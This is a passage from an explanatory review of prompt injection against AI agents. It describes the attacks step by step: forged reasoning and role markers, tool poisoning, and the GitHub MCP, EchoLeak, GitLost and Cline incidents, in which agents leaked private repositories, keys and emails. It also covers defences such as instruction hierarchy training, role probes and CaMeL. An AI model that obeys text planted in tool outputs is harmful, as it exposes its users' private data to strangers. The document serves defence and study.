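Forgeries also worked when they arrived through a tool. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a Wikipedia page in which they had hidden a command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone led the agent to try to send the file in 0 to 2% of trials, except with gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. When they added forged reasoning, the rate rose to between 56% and 70%. These figures include failed uploads.

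The quality of the argument made almost no difference. Forgeries that justified compliance by something absurd, such as the colour of the user's shirt, did about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%). But when Ye and colleagues had the same arguments rewritten in ordinary prose, success fell from 61% to 10%. Changing only the clipped sentence structure lowered it to 26%, and replacing a single characteristic two-word phrase lowered it to 42%. (They attribute these finer results to gpt-oss-20b, but the starting figure of 61% matches the average of all six models, and elsewhere they put gpt-oss-20b above 80%.)

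The cue can be as small as a space. In gpt-oss-20b's format, reasoning often begins with "The" directly after a marker, so the tokeniser uses a version of the word with no space in front. That token alone strongly raised CoTness, but the version with a space, which occurs in the middle of sentences, did not.

### Confusion as a predictor

The probes need only the hidden states of the text the model has read, so they can measure CoTness before the model generates anything. Ye and colleagues measured it in all 626 attempts on StrongREJECT, half with the original forgeries and half with the rewritten ones. The success rate was 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest. The forgeries averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning.

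Rewriting a forgery changes its words as well as its CoTness, so this comparison can't fully separate their effects. The agent experiment separates them better because Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and measured Userness on its tokens only. They placed the command in 212 frames. Some stated who was speaking, some imitated the chat formats of other models, and some gave no sign of a role. Over 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

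They also fitted a regression to check whether Userness predicts anything beyond the role that the frame declares:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = −2.16 + 6.01 U + 0.84 (if the frame declares a user) − 0.64 (if it declares a tool).

Here p is the probability of success and U is the Userness, from 0 to 1. For a frame that declares the assistant role, an increase in U from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the predicted success from 17% to 70%. The extra terms for the declared role are small by comparison. This is strong evidence that the probe measures something relevant to the attack, though only in one model. Altering the hidden states directly would be a stricter test of whether the confusion causes the compliance, but Ye and colleagues didn't do this.

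### Forged markers

Chat templates give an attacker something else to imitate. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, took ordinary injected instructions and wrapped them in forged role markers, so that part of a tool's output looked like a new system message followed by a new user message. They compared the wrapped and plain versions on two benchmarks of attacks on agents, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The success rates, in per cent, were:

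| Model | InjecAgent, plain | InjecAgent, forged markers | AgentDojo, plain | AgentDojo, forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5 | 39.4 | 17.5 | 54.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 14.2 | 0.3 | 51.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1 | 79.4 | 1.0 | 17.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 57.3 | 0.3 | 20.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 5.9 | 29.3 |
| Grok-2 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 6.1 | 19.3 |
| Average | 15.1 | 45.9 | 5.2 | 32.1 |

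Grok-2's results on InjecAgent hardly changed. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because its template has only weak separators between roles, so a forged separator carries little authority.

In a second version, the tool output contained an invented seven-turn conversation in which a "user" and an "assistant" gradually agreed on the attacker's request. Written as plain text, the conversation averaged 7.7% on InjecAgent, about half the average for the simple instruction. With forged markers, which made it look like part of the model's own history, it averaged 52.3%.

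An attacker doesn't need to know the target's exact template. Markers from gpt-oss raised the success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6.4% to 40.1%, although OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's template. But poorly matched markers can make an attack less effective. Against Llama 4 on InjecAgent, every other model's markers did worse than no markers. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for effective templates and reports an average success rate of 79.76% on AgentDojo against seven closed models.

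### What stripping the reserved tokens leaves

If the harness encodes tool outputs as plain text, an attacker can't use them to insert real special tokens. This protection is important because a start token inserted by an attacker would be indistinguishable from one the harness wrote.

A web page can still spell out a marker in ordinary tokens, though, and the result resembles the real one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested how much that resemblance is worth. They cite a 2026 study by Zhan and colleagues that found such attacks less effective without the real special tokens. In their own tests, the tokeniser split every forged marker into ordinary text, and they combined the markers with text in the style of a user. They also measured how often each model carried out the same task when the real user requested it, since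 a model may refuse a harmful task from anyone. On the office tasks in AgentDojo, the results were:

| Model | Injected rate as a share of the user's rate | Carried out when injected | Carried out when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
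| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

Four of the six models gave a forged user nearly as much authority as the real one. The test favored the attacker because the harness inserted the injected text without replacing characters such as line breaks and quotation marks with escape codes. With AgentDojo's standard output format, which escapes these characters, the attack no longer worked on Claude Opus 5 but still reached a ratio of 86.6% on GPT-5.4. With another escaped format, it reached 83.6% on Opus 5. Formatting can therefore block a particular forgery without protecting the model in general.

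A harness could also delete anything that looks like a marker. Chang and colleagues tried to defeat such a filter by randomly changing a tenth of the characters in their markers, and the altered versions still succeeded more often than the plain attacks on all three models they tested. A broader filter would catch more, but a coding agent sometimes has to read files that contain chat templates, and the filter would damage those files.

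Filters of this kind do not stop imitation of style. The reasoning that Ye and colleagues forged contained only ordinary words and no markers, so removing its style would mean rewriting every page the agent reads. Rewriting did work against their forgeries, but as a routine defence it would change the wording of legitimate documents. It would also be less effective against user-style commands, which have no single style to remove.

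### Two cues, and why training doesn't choose between them

Ye and colleagues attribute models' judgments of who is speaking mostly to style. Edelman and colleagues found that models use both content and structure, and that the balance differs between models. They asked models whether a given snippet came from a tool result, in conversations that contained either misleading content or fake markers around random web text. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about misleading content but failed when the markers were fake. GPT-5.4 was wrong more often about content. The two papers' findings partly overlap, since many of the frames with the highest Userness in Ye and colleagues' agent experiment imitated chat formats.

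Edelman and colleagues also worked out how a very small transformer, with two layers, could track roles. In simplified form, its score for a message is

z = (1 − w) C + w r,

and the model treats the message as the user's if z is positive and as a tool's if z is negative. C measures how much the content resembles a user's text. The value of r is +1 if the latest role label reads "user" and −1 if it reads "tool". The weight w sets how much the model relies on labels.

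Suppose a tool message contains user-style text with C = 0.6. With w = 0.2, the score is 0.48 − 0.20 = 0.28, so the model treats the text as the user's. With w = 0.8, the score is 0.12 − 0.80 = −0.68, so the model correctly treats it as tool output. But if the text also contains a fake user label and the model accepts it, r becomes +1 and the score is 0.12 + 0.80 = 0.92, and relying more on labels has made this attack stronger.

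The correct rule would accept a label only after a real special token, and it is simple enough for a two-layer transformer to implement. But on conversations without fake labels, a model that accepts only real labels produces exactly the same outputs as one that also accepts fake ones. Their losses are equal, so training on such conversations doesn't favor the correct rule.

Edelman and colleagues found support for this argument in a small experiment. After ordinary training on conversations, a two-layer model judged who was speaking by content and resisted fake markers alone. When they then trained it to ignore misleading content, it learned to do so but became vulnerable to fake markers, and attacks that combined both cues still worked almost as well as before. Similarly, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B against one kind of forgery worked on new examples of that kind but hardly helped against the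 other.

### An inference about the loss mask

The loss mask keeps tool outputs out of the loss, but it probably offers no protection against forged roles, because training still rewards the model for acting on their contents. This is an inference from how training works. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Edelman and colleagues compared models trained with and without the mask.

The first half follows almost directly from the definition. The model's next call or answer still counts in the loss, and the model writes it with the tool output in its context. In Search-R1's question about the perfume, the model could earn a reward by taking the singer's name from the first passage and searching for it, so training strengthened the passage's influence on the next action. Ye and colleagues make a related theoretical argument that masking input tokens frees their hidden states to serve whatever comes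 later. The two-layer model of Edelman and colleagues is also consistent with this, because it was still vulnerable to forged messages even though its loss after pretraining covered only the assistant's messages.

Using a fact from a tool output is different from obeying an instruction in one, so a model could learn to copy a singer's name without learning to do whatever a web page asks. But many ordinary tool outputs contain instructions that an agent ought to follow. An error message may name a package to install, and a project's documentation may list the commands that build it. An agent that follows them finishes the task and earns the reward. An injected instruction can look much the same and differ mainly in who wrote it and why.

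Reward can also teach a model to resist injected instructions. If a rollout contains an injected instruction and the agent fails by following it, the negative advantage makes that action less likely, even with the mask in place. The tasks and rewards, not the mask, therefore determine whether the model learns to follow such instructions or resist them, so developers who want resistance have to include attacks in the training.

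### Training models to rank roles

OpenAI researchers proposed this kind of training in 2024 under the name instruction hierarchy. The original hierarchy ranked system messages first, then user messages, then tool outputs. OpenAI later added the developer role between system and user, and Harmony uses that order.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a newer training set from OpenAI, state the rule formally. Let B_0 be the set of all possible responses and C_i the set that the i-th role's instructions allow, starting from the highest role. Then

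B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if that set isn't empty, and B_i = B_{i−1} otherwise.

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's request. The rule is less clear about injection. For example, a user may ask for a summary of a page that contains an instruction to send an email as well. The agent could do both, so the rule, read literally, allows it to follow the page's instruction. Protection needs the further principle that tool outputs provide information and have no authority to give orders. The long version of ChatInject exploits this gap by presenting the attacker's request as an addition to the user's task.

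Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on simple tasks, such as keeping a password secret or including a certain word. A second model wrote a lower-ranked message that conflicted with the task, tried it on the model in training, and revised it using the results. A short Python program, rather than another model, graded each response to set the reward. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as failure.

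Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections, but only from 88% to 91% on the public CyberSecEval 2. The model's win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

The internal injection test used a fixed set of attacks, and attackers who can adapt do better. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the models on tasks from the training set's families, with a bounty for success:

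| System | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The attackers made about 52 attempts per task on the trained model, compared with 33 on the original. An attacker needs only one success, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently had a 0.4% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success. The true figure is probably lower, because real attempts aren't independent and every attempt may fail on some tasks, but a program can easily make 1,000 attempts. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the fixed defender, the attacker's success rate also climbed steadily.

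*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking beyond the usual three or four levels, and cites a benchmark on which open models score about half as well when instructions conflict as when they agree. More levels don't help with a forged role, because a model that mistakes part of a web page for a user message should obey it under the ranking. Guo and colleagues report a clear improvement against attacks that inserted a fake system message, so training can teach a model to resist some forgeries. The results for Qwen3.5-27B suggest that this resistance may not extend to other forgeries.

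### Checking the model's reading against the harness

The harness wrote the real role labels, so the true role of every token is known. Edelman and colleagues use this to detect forgeries. They run a role probe over each tool output and raise an alarm if the probe classifies any part of it as text from another role.

Edelman and colleagues first asked the model who had written each passage. This worked until the injected text included an instruction about how to answer. Gemma 4 31B then misattributed almost none of the injections, so the check, which looked for misattributions, missed them. They also used a probe, which doesn't depend on the model's answer. They trained it on whole conversations, where Ye and colleagues had used single messages, and it worked best when every training message consisted of random tokens. It separated clean conversations from successful forgeries almost perfectly,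 and did better than probes trained on examples of real attacks.

Other results with probes are more mixed. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the original role probes to detect injections in user messages, and they scored between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes trained directly on attacks can also raise false alarms. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a standard probe on Qwen3-8B flagged 98% of harmless texts that resembled attacks. Adding clean runs and such look-alikes to the training data reduced this to 6%.

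A role probe also needs access to hidden states, so a developer who uses a model through an API can't run one. And it detects only forged roles. If a model correctly processes a sentence as tool output but follows it anyway, the probe's result matches the harness's role label, so the probe doesn't flag the sentence.

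## The GitHub demonstration: from a public issue to a private repository

In May 2025, the Zurich security company Invariant Labs got an AI agent to publish private information from its user's GitHub account. GitHub is a site where programmers keep code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can open an issue on a public repository, usually to report a bug or ask for a change. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the attack, which required only one such issue.

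The agent was Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application. It reached GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting a harness to tools. An MCP server is a program that sends the harness a list of tools, with a description and schema for each, and runs the calls the harness passes to it. GitHub publishes its own MCP server. According to GitHub's installation guide, the user creates a personal access token, which lets the server act on the user's account, and chooses the token's permissions. If the token covers private repositories, the agent can read those too.

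### From the issue to the pull request

Invariant Labs used a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one, which held a simple Pacman game. The researchers then opened an issue on the Pacman repository, as any stranger could have done. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, they asked in the issue for information about the project's author and a list of the author's other repositories to be added to the README, the file that introduces a project.

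The user's request was harmless. The copy of the post in the AI Incident Database's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) gives it as "Have a look at issues in my open source repo pacman and address them!" The rest went like this:

| Step | What happened | Permission used | What the user could have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Call | The agent asked for the issues in the Pacman repository | Reading a public repository | A routine request |
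| 2. Output | The issues came back, and **untrusted text entered the context** | None | The planted issue, in plain English |
| 3. Calls | The agent read from the user's private repositories | The user's own access to them | Repositories that the request hadn't mentioned |
| 4. Output | Private data entered the context | None | The data, in the tool output |
| 5. Call | The agent opened a pull request (a proposed change) on the Pacman repository | Writing to a public repository | The private data, in the call's arguments |

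The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Anyone can read a pull request on a public repository, so this information was exposed even though the user never merged the change into the README.

Every call was valid and within the token's permissions. Constrained decoding would have allowed them all, and a log of the calls would have been accurate. The attack didn't need a forged role, because the user had asked the agent to address the issues and a request to add something to the README is a normal issue. A model could have recognised the text as tool output and still acted on it.

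Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the agent at step 3 or step 5. But Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* points out that the MCP specification calls for human approval, but that checking every call becomes a burden when an agent makes many. Approval protects users only if they read each call's arguments, because opening a pull request is a normal part of fixing an issue.

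This was one demonstration with one model, and Invariant Labs gives no success rate. As the company says, any agent that uses the server is exposed, whatever its model, but other models might follow the instructions in the planted issue less often. Invariant Labs has a commercial interest because it sells software for preventing such attacks, but readers can follow the sequence of calls without relying on its judgment.

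### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives a simple condition for this kind of theft. According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an attacker can steal data if one agent combines three things:

- access to private data;
- exposure to text that an attacker can control;
- a way to send data out.

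GitHub's server provided all three, through private repositories, public issues and pull requests. More often they come from different tools, such as one that reads a company's files, one that reads web pages and one that sends email. MCP makes it easy to connect tools from different suppliers, so a user can create the dangerous combination without installing any tool that looks dangerous on its own.

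Removing any one of the condition's three parts prevents the theft even if the model obeys the attacker. Without access to the private repositories, the agent in the demonstration could have published only what was already public. If it had been unable to send data out, it could have shown the salary only to the user.

Filters that try to recognise malicious text only make an attack less likely to succeed, and an attacker can keep opening new issues until one gets through. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks.

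The condition covers only data theft. Untrusted text could lead an agent that can delete files to do serious damage, even if the agent has no access to private data and no way to send it out.

### What GitHub changed

Invariant Labs says the demonstration exploited no flaw in the server's code, so GitHub couldn't solve the problem with a patch to the server. It recommends that the harness enforce a rule of one repository per session. For any earlier call *a* and new call *b*, the harness stops *b* if

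repo(a) ≠ repo(b) or owner(a) ≠ owner(b).

In the demonstration, the rule would have stopped the agent at step 3, before it read any private data. Enforcing the rule requires no judgment about what the issue means. But it blocks legitimate work across two repositories, such as updating a library and the application that uses it. It also covers only the tools on its list, so an agent with a separate email tool could still send out the contents of a single private repository.

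In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning the inputs of tool calls to public repositories for exposed secrets, such as access keys, and, by default, blocking calls that contain them. It named prompt injection as one of the reasons. The scan limits what an agent can send out, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the pull request in the demonstration, because a salary isn't the kind of secret it looks for.

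In December, as GitHub (2025) announced, the server also began removing invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues and pull requests before the model reads them. This is on by default, but the issue in the demonstration was in ordinary visible text, so the filter would have let it through. GitHub also offers several optional settings that remove part of Willison's combination:

| Setting | Part it removes | Cost to the user |
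|---|---|---|
| Lockdown mode, which hides public content from people who can't change the repository's code | Most untrusted text | The agent can't read bug reports from outsiders |
| Read-only mode | Sending data out through GitHub | The agent can't open pull requests |
| A list of permitted tools | Whichever part the omitted tools provided | The agent can't do tasks that need them |

Lockdown mode fits the demonstration most closely because the attacker was an outsider. Someone proposed a similar filter soon after the demonstration, but DevClass called it crude because it would hide many useful contributions. Lockdown mode also has to identify correctly who is trusted. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) describes a flaw in servers shared by several users, where lockdown mode used the first user's credentials for everyone's checks.

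### EchoLeak: one email and no click

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs reported a vulnerability in it, which they named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could extract data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything.

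Copilot had the same three capabilities as the agent in the GitHub demonstration. It could read private company data, receive untrusted text through an email, and send data out through a web address. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, describes the general method, in which the model writes private data into the address of a link and the attacker's server records the address when someone opens it. EchoLeak extended this method to work without a click. Willison notes elsewhere that loading an image can also send data out, and applications often load images automatically.

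Reddy and Gujral report that EchoLeak evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions and its filter for removing links. Human approval of tool calls wouldn't have helped much either, because a link or image address is part of the assistant's answer. The GitHub agent sent its data in a separate call, which the user could have refused.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished patching EchoLeak in May 2025, before Aim Labs published the details on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the flaw had a critical severity score of 9.3, but Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in a real attack. Microsoft could fix the flaw for everyone, without customers having to do anything, because it runs the whole service, whereas GitHub supplies only the server and users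 choose the agent, permissions and other tools.

### Instructions in the tool's own description

In both cases, the attacker's text arrived while the agent was working. A malicious MCP server can put its text in a tool description, which reaches the model earlier because the harness supplies all tool descriptions before the model makes any call. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) calls this tool poisoning.

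The description's position may give the attacker an advantage. In Harmony, function definitions are part of the developer message, which ranks above the user. An instruction hidden in a definition would therefore officially outrank the user's request, even without forged markers.

Invariant Labs tested two versions on Cursor, a popular coding agent. The first used a tool that appeared to add two numbers but also accepted a piece of text. Its description included an instruction to fill in that text with the contents of private files. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read a configuration file and a private SSH key, which gives access to other computers. It then passed both as arguments in the tool call, which sent them to the attacker's server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but even the expanded view didn't show the key.

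In the second test, the agent had a trusted email tool from one server and the false addition tool from another. The addition tool's description gave a made-up reason to send all emails to the attacker's address. The agent sent the user's emails there, even when the user had named another recipient. It did not have to call the addition tool. A log of tool names would have listed only the email tool, and the wrong address appeared only in the arguments.

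These were also demonstrations. Invariant Labs recommends showing users the full tool descriptions and storing a hash of each one, a short code that changes if the text does. The hash is necessary because a server can replace a harmless description after the user approves it. It doesn't help if the user approved a malicious description without reading it.

### When a stranger can start the agent

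In the first GitHub demonstration, the attacker had to wait for the user to ask about the issues, but newer systems can start an agent automatically. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that on 7 July 2026 the security company Noma disclosed an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run AI agents on repository tasks. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), assigning an issue started the workflow, which then read the issue. The workflow could post a public comment and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

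This attack used a public comment instead of a pull request but was otherwise much the same as the one in May 2025. It was again a demonstration by researchers, who said no change to the code could fix the problem, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. The article also reported that GitHub had not yet documented the problem.

Microsoft (2026) observed injection attempts outside the laboratory, in public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors. One attacker hid instructions in an HTML comment, which the website doesn't display but the model can read.

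The coding tool Cline was the target of a confirmed attack in February 2026. Its developers had set up a Claude agent in December 2025 to sort incoming issues. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of the incident, explains that any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run shell commands. An attacker could therefore write an issue title that led the agent to run their program.

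The security researcher Adnan Khan found in *Clinejection* that the workflow inserted the issue's title into the agent's prompt. A model that followed every role label correctly would therefore have treated the attacker's words as part of its instructions, because they didn't arrive as tool output. In a copy of the repository, Claude ran Khan's test program on every attempt.

The agent had few permissions and couldn't change Cline's code. But its workflow shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the workflow that published nightly releases. An attacker could plant altered files there and use them to steal the publishing keys when the release workflow next ran. A check of the agent's permissions would have missed this, because the most valuable secrets were in the release workflow.

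Khan reported the vulnerability on 1 January and, after several attempts to reach Cline, published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys. It deleted the wrong key for npm, a public registry of software packages, and left the exposed one active. On 10 February, Khan forwarded an anonymous claim that someone held working keys, and Cline replied that it had replaced them all.

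A week later, someone used the remaining npm key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program they hadn't asked for. Rizwan says the release contained no malicious code and that nobody accessed user data. The harm was small, but someone could have used the same key to publish something much worse.

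The unauthorised release certainly happened, and prompt injection probably played a part in it. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. Cline has since stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing keys and replaced its long-lived npm keys with credentials tied to a specific workflow. It says any future agent of this kind will have read-only access and no shell.

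## CaMeL: keeping tool outputs away from the model that plans the calls

In an ordinary agent, the model that reads an attacker's text also chooses the next call, which is why one planted GitHub issue could expose a salary. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed giving these jobs to different models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

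Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea into a system called CaMeL (from "capabilities for machine learning") in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They also found a flaw in the original proposal, which Willison acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

### Sending Bob a document

In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The user adds that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. From this request alone, the privileged model writes a program in a restricted version of Python. In simplified form, it looks like this:

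```
notes = find_recent_meeting_notes()
name = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter then runs the program and stores the notes in a variable, whose contents the privileged model never reads. For the second and third lines, the quarantined model reads the notes and returns a value of a fixed type, such as an email address.

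Suppose a stranger has added a sentence to the notes telling the model to delete the user's files. Only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't call any tools. The privileged model wrote the program before the notes were read, and the program contains no call that deletes files. The sentence can't add one, however persuasive it is. Forged role markers don't help the attacker either, because the privileged model never reads them.

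But the attacker can still corrupt the values. The sentence might lead the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. The program would then make exactly the calls the user wanted and send the document to the wrong person. This was the flaw in the two-model proposal. CaMeL's answer is to check a policy before every call:

| Attacker's aim | Two models only | Two models and a suitable policy |
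|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's files | Impossible, since the program has no such call | Impossible |
| Send the document to the attacker | Possible | The interpreter stops the call or asks the user |
| Send Bob a different document | Possible | Possible if Bob may read that document |
| Put a false statement in a summary | Possible | Possible |

If the program contains a condition, the attacker may also be able to choose which branch runs. For example, a program might send the document immediately if the notes describe it as public, and otherwise ask the user first. A false description in the notes would then make the program send the document without asking. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, but they don't count it as a hijacking, because the privileged model wrote both branches.

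### Tracking where each value came from

The policies depend on tags, which Debenedetti and colleagues call capabilities. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, each tool output gets two. *Sources* records where the value came from, and *Readers* lists who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their tags. If the program computes z from x and y, then

Sources(z) = Sources(x) ∪ Sources(y)

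Readers(z) = Readers(x) ∩ Readers(y).

Bob's address therefore still has the meeting notes among its sources, even after the quarantined model has reduced the notes to one line. If the user had typed the address in the request, its only source would be the user.

Each policy is a short Python function. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call. In the banking example that Nikolaou and colleagues give, the agent may change a password only if the new password comes from a trusted source. For the email to Bob, a policy could require

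recipient ∈ Readers(document).

If Bob already has access to the document, the system sends the email without interruption. If the quarantined model has returned the attacker's address, the check fails, and the system can refuse the call or ask the user to approve it. The check doesn't have to recognise an attack, so it would also stop a legitimate email to a colleague who doesn't have access to the document.

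### AgentDojo, the usual test

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built before CaMeL. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, while an attacker's text tries to get it to send money elsewhere. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment:

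40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases, from 97 user tasks.

The benchmark reports the share of user tasks the agent solves when there is no attack, the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects, and the share in which the attacker achieves their goal. Short programs check the final state of the environment, because the same injected text that misleads the agent might also mislead a language model acting as judge.

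*AutoDojo* (2026) compares agents with and without CaMeL on three of the four environments. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Tasks solved, no defence | Tasks solved, CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 26.3 | 58.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 | 52.6 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 | 28.1 | 50.4 | 0.3 |

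These results are for a fixed set of attacks. CaMeL's three attack rates did not change when AutoDojo generated the attacks, as you'd expect from a defence that doesn't depend on how the attacker words the text.

CaMeL's security results are consistent across studies, but its task success varies widely. Nikolaou and colleagues found that it solved 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts the original result at 67%. Differences in models and policies probably explain much of this variation.

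Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how the policies affect task success. They ran the 16 banking tasks three times each with GPT-5.2. CaMeL succeeded in 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. With another model, MiMo-v2.5, successes fell from 34 to 18.

The policies added little security in this test. Across the two models, five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs without the policies, and none succeeded in 588 with them. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 banking cases, the attack needs a call that the program for the user's task would never contain. A fixed program is enough to stop those attacks. But the benchmark's attackers mostly try to give the agent new instructions. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would try to corrupt an address or an amount instead, and the policies would then matter much more.

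Garby and colleagues also discuss the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In the first, the user told the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file that the attacker had changed. Debenedetti and colleagues say CaMeL is not meant to stop this attack. In the second, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark counted the attacker's words in the quotation as a successful attack.

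### Costs of planning in advance

CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for a tool's output without access to that output, so it needs a description of the format beforehand. An ordinary agent can work without one because it receives the output before using it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the return format to every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably well. Harmony's function definitions wouldn't provide this information, because they declare every return type as "any".

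Better documentation doesn't solve the problem when the steps are in the untrusted text. In the GitHub demonstration, the user asked the agent to address the open issues, and no model can plan that work without knowing what the issues are. AgentDojo has a similar banking task, in which the agent must read a file and follow its instructions. In the reruns by Garby and colleagues with policies off, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a loop that took each instruction from the file and called whichever tool the instruction required. This gave the file's author control over the calls, which CaMeL is supposed to prevent, and an attack succeeded.

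AgentDojo may understate this drop in task completion, because few of its tasks require replanning. *AgentDyn* (2026) focuses on tasks that do, and reports that GPT-4o solved far fewer of them with any of the tested defences than with none. Even Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, fell from solving about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo to 53.4% on AgentDyn.

CaMeL lowers task success less for more capable models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates industrial tasks to four others. Giving every agent CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The tests used no policies, so these losses come only from planning in advance.

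Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools will end up with inconsistent rules. Strict rules also block legitimate tasks. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks, 17 were blocked by both CaMeL and their extension of it.

A blocked task can continue if the user approves the call, but users tire of approving calls, as they did with Claude Desktop. Debenedetti and colleagues say that prompt injection is not solved, partly because policies need upkeep and users get fatigued. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't simply add more AI, but he is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

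The extra computation is modest by comparison. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, reports using 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A related defence called Fides, which consults its planner at every step, used 29.6 times as many. The quarantined model can also be small, since extracting an address is easier than writing a program. Willison points out that it could run on the user's own machine, so the company that hosts the privileged model would never receive the private data.

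### Trained resistance and filters

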